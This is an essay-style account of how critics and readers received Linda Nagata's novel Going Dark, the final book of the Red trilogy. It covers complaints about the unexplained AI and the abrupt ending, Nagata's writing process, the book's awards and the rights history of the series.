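In Lightspeed, Andrew Liptak called the trilogy excellent and the last book a decent end to it, but thought the book fell short of what the first two had promised. He wrote that Shelley's story comes to an "abrupt and not entirely pleasing halt" and that much of the momentum fizzles out. He was left wondering what the Red's end game is, why Shelley was chosen, and how the story ends, and he thought these gaps kept the trilogy from being truly great. Liptak disclosed that he had published a related story of Nagata's in an anthology, which suggests he was not predisposed to dislike the book.

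Part of his disappointment is political. He takes the trilogy to imply that saving the world from a few powerful people would require a much larger change in who holds power, and he notes that Nagata doesn't go that far. Instead, Shelley deals with one crisis after another.

Nicoll didn't complain about the ending, but he was bothered by the "rather discomforting view of the future", in which people's main defence against scheming oligarchs is a set of cold, inhuman intellects. He pointed out that taking orders from a mysterious mentor is as typical of cultists with a mad god as of costumed heroes. His unease depends on not knowing what the Red wants, so a full explanation might have spoiled the effect. Letson, looking back on the trilogy, called the Red's agenda "not so much inhuman as unhuman" and didn't treat its strangeness as a fault either.

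### What readers complained about

Readers were often blunter. They complained that Nagata never explains the Red, that the plot stops too suddenly, and that the characters are thinner than before, though they tended to run these separate complaints together.

Tim Hicks, on Goodreads, was content with what happens to Shelley but felt that after some 1,400 pages he should know what Nagata thinks the Red is and what it is trying to do. The blogger Siderite thought the ending didn't really resolve any of the important questions from the first book. Michael Burnam-Fink objected that the Red "acts mostly as a literal deus ex machina", a power that arrives from outside the plot to solve the characters' problems.

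Burnam-Fink's charge doesn't fit the Arctic raid very well, since the Red causes much of the trouble there. But the Red supplies submarines and forged orders when the plot requires the squad to get somewhere, and it fails when the plot requires them to be stranded. Nagata gives only loose rules for what the Red can do, so a reader can't easily predict whether it will help or fail. That seems a fair criticism even if the Red rescues nobody.

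Burnam-Fink also thought that the later seasons of *Person of Interest* handled these topics "way better". In that American television series, which ran from 2011 to 2016, an AI watches people through surveillance systems and alerts a small team to violent crimes before they happen. The later seasons set it against a rival AI. Burnam-Fink doesn't say what the series did better, but one obvious advantage is that the AI's builder is a main character who can explain what he made it for, while nobody in the trilogy can do that for the Red. Liptak had made the same comparison in praise of the first novel, because characters in both stories speak of an AI as a god. When Liptak brought up the series in his interview, Nagata talked about AI in fiction generally rather than the show.

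The abrupt ending bothered even readers who enjoyed the book. Yevgeniy Brikman gave it four out of five on his website, but wrote that the constant action left little room for character development or a satisfying finale, and that the book reaches no conclusion on any of the larger issues. On the reader-review site The StoryGraph, vinayvasan thought the first 90 percent of the novel was fantastic but then felt the victim of a "bait and switch". Charles, on Goodreads, called it a "non-ending". Darlington30 thought Going Dark was the best of the three books but still found the ending a little too brief.

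Justine missed the emotional side of the earlier novels and wanted a relationship story. Scott found the missions repetitive and didn't care what happened until near the end. Sorcered, writing in Romanian, thought the new squad members were so generic that Nagata could have killed them all without upsetting anyone. Burnam-Fink was surprised at how normal the characters find it to be officially dead and working for a rogue AI.

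Nagata created this difficulty by faking Shelley's death, which separates him from almost everyone readers already cared about. Darlington30 liked the result and thought that having less emotional material freed Nagata to write better action.

Other readers welcomed the lack of answers. Scott ended up liking the open finale despite his complaints. Rachel thought the ending answered quite a few questions and left others open, as life does. Alex, writing in Italian, thought it avoided a real risk of banal solutions. On The StoryGraph, one reader said the book tied up a lot of loose ends, while another wasn't sure what it had resolved.

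### Would explaining the Red have helped?

An explanation of the Red would have satisfied Tim Hicks and answered Liptak's questions about the end game and the choice of Shelley. It would have done less to fix the sudden stop, because Nagata could have explained what the Red wants and still ended on the same page. She could also have written another chapter about Shelley's life without explaining the Red. An explanation would not have helped Justine and Scott, who missed certain characters.

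Tim Hicks himself increasingly felt that Nagata had no choice, because every resolution he could think of would have painted her into a corner. He doesn't list them, but examples are easy to find. Shelley would look foolish for quitting if the Red turned out to be kind and wise, and would have spent three books as its dupe if it turned out to be malicious. A humbler answer, such as an old marketing program still carrying out its instructions, would probably have annoyed readers who had waited 1,400 pages for it.

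Shelley also tells the story himself, so readers can know only what he knows. The blog review *Going Dark by Linda Nagata* makes this point in Nagata's favour and compares it to real life, where ordinary people learn only part of what governments do in secret. The reviewer was still sometimes disappointed that the Red stays in the background.

This is a good defence of not explaining the Red, but it doesn't excuse the rest. Lindsay complained on Goodreads that readers already knew the main things about the Red before the third book, so there was little left to discover except Shelley's fate. If Nagata wasn't going to reveal more about the Red, she needed to give readers something else to find out.

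In February 2026, the novel had 1,582 ratings on Goodreads, with a mean of about 3.84: 358 five-star, 713 four-star, 417 three-star, 85 two-star and 9 one-star. These ratings can't be used to tell how common each view of the ending is. They cover the whole book, so someone who loved the battles and hated the last chapter might still have given it four stars. Most of these readers had also finished the two earlier novels, and people who disliked those had presumably stopped reading the series.

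### Nagata's account of writing it

Siderite guessed that publishers had forced Nagata to turn one good book into a trilogy and that her heart wasn't in it. The dates don't support this. Nagata told Liptak she was writing the opening of *The Trials* during the court martial of Chelsea Manning, the soldier who leaked secret US documents. The court martial was in 2013, before the Nebula nomination that led to Nagata's contract with Saga Press.

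Nagata found *Going Dark* the hardest of the three to write. In *And now, to wait…* (Nagata, 2015), she estimated that a solid draft took about eight months, compared with five for *The Red* and seven for *The Trials*. Her direction for the book changed radically once she got past the opening, and she thought this made the story much better.

Nagata had particular trouble with the ending. In *1st Drafts & Copyedits*, Nagata (2014) described staring at a screen and wondering how to finish book three. She had thought of a way to add tension to the last big scene, but couldn't work out the motives of one obscure character, whom she didn't name. She decided to write "an" ending first and find "the" ending in revision. This difficulty was unusual for her. She told readers on Reddit that her early stories without a planned ending had always been disasters, so she now insists on having one before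 she starts, even if she doesn't use it.

Nagata's editor at Saga, Joe Monti, had sent his notes by May 2015, and she described the changes he wanted as fairly minor. He apparently didn't ask her to explain the Red, which would have been a large change.

Nagata told Liptak that the book had to conclude the story in a meaningful way without repeating the earlier books or getting out of control. She said science fiction writers are tempted to push events far past plausibility and reach for "an alternate, essentially spiritual dimension". She wanted to avoid that and keep to the reality of war, a soldier's experience and the harm it does him. The story sometimes felt tangled, and she constantly replotted it, but she was satisfied with the result.

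Her answer helps explain why the book has no scene in which the Red reveals itself. She never says that she considered such a scene, but it would have come close to the kind of climax she wanted to avoid, especially in a series where soldiers compare the Red to God. Her answer doesn't explain why the last pages are so brief, because a novel about the harm war does could easily have spent longer on what Shelley does afterwards. Nagata's other books may explain that better. SF Encyclopedia remarks that none of her tales "seems to come to a permanent halt", and a reader on Reddit told her that her 2001 novel *Limit of Vision* had also seemed to be heading for a sequel.

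### Awards and later history

Despite its unresolved ending, *Going Dark* tied for second place in the John W. Campbell Memorial Award, a jury prize for the year's best science fiction novel. It shared second with Adam Roberts's *The Thing Itself*, behind Eleanor Lerman's *Radiomen*, according to Locus' *2016 Campbell and Sturgeon Awards Winners* (2016). The other finalists included Kim Stanley Robinson's *Aurora* and Neal Stephenson's *Seveneves*. *The Trials*, published the same year as *Going Dark*, isn't in Locus' *2016 Campbell Memorial Award Finalists* (2016), so the jurors evidently preferred the last book to the middle one. *Going Dark* also made Locus magazine's Recommended Reading List.

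Nagata had no plans for more stories about the Red, although she told Liptak "never say never". In *Work-In-Progress Report*, Nagata (2016) wrote that she found the trilogy emotionally hard to let go of. Her next novel, *The Last Good Man* (2017), returned to near-future war in a different world, with autonomous weapons and no godlike AI.

Nagata has since published one more piece about the Red, a short scene titled *A Vignette From the Story World of The Red* (Nagata, 2019). She had written it a couple of years earlier for a strategy paper on future risks that never came out. The scene takes place after Coma Day and doesn't continue the story of *Going Dark*. A man has walked into a high-security prison and murdered the engineer who built the Coma Day bombs, then apparently killed himself. The president wants to know how this could happen, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff blames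 the Red.

The president doubts that the Red exists, and nobody can see what it would gain, since the engineer had already told his interrogators everything and the public didn't know he was in custody. An ethicist suggests that it might be a chance to "reconsider what it is we do behind closed doors", and gets a sour look. The vice president would like to destroy the Red, but the national security advisor replies that this would destroy civilisation too. The chairman proposes to treat it like China or Russia, by learning what it wants, helping it when that suits the United States and blocking it when it doesn't. He also wants to find a way to control it before anyone else does, because whoever controls it will have secret access to most of the world.

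Nagata leaves the Red unexplained in this scene. Like Shelley, the country's most powerful officials see what has happened and have to guess why. The chairman's plan is also uncomfortably close to what the squad's enemies attempt in *Going Dark*.

A fourth novel would be hard to justify commercially. Saga had released each book in hardcover, paperback and ebook at the same time, which made the trilogy affordable but, as Nagata (2016) noted in *One Year Anniversary*, meant there was no later paperback release to bring new publicity. Sales stayed low, and Nagata stopped promoting the books once it was clear they wouldn't earn back her advance. She had expected the first novel to be her breakout, so the ending of the third can't explain much of the trilogy's poor sales.

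She asked Saga for the rights a few years later, but the publisher refused. She asked again early in 2025, and it agreed. Her own company now sells the ebooks worldwide, and the Audible audiobooks are still available. Saga's paperbacks and hardcovers are out of print, but Nagata (2025), in *Some news and recommended reading*, offered US readers signed sets of her author copies at $26 for the paperbacks and $50 for the hardcovers, including postage.
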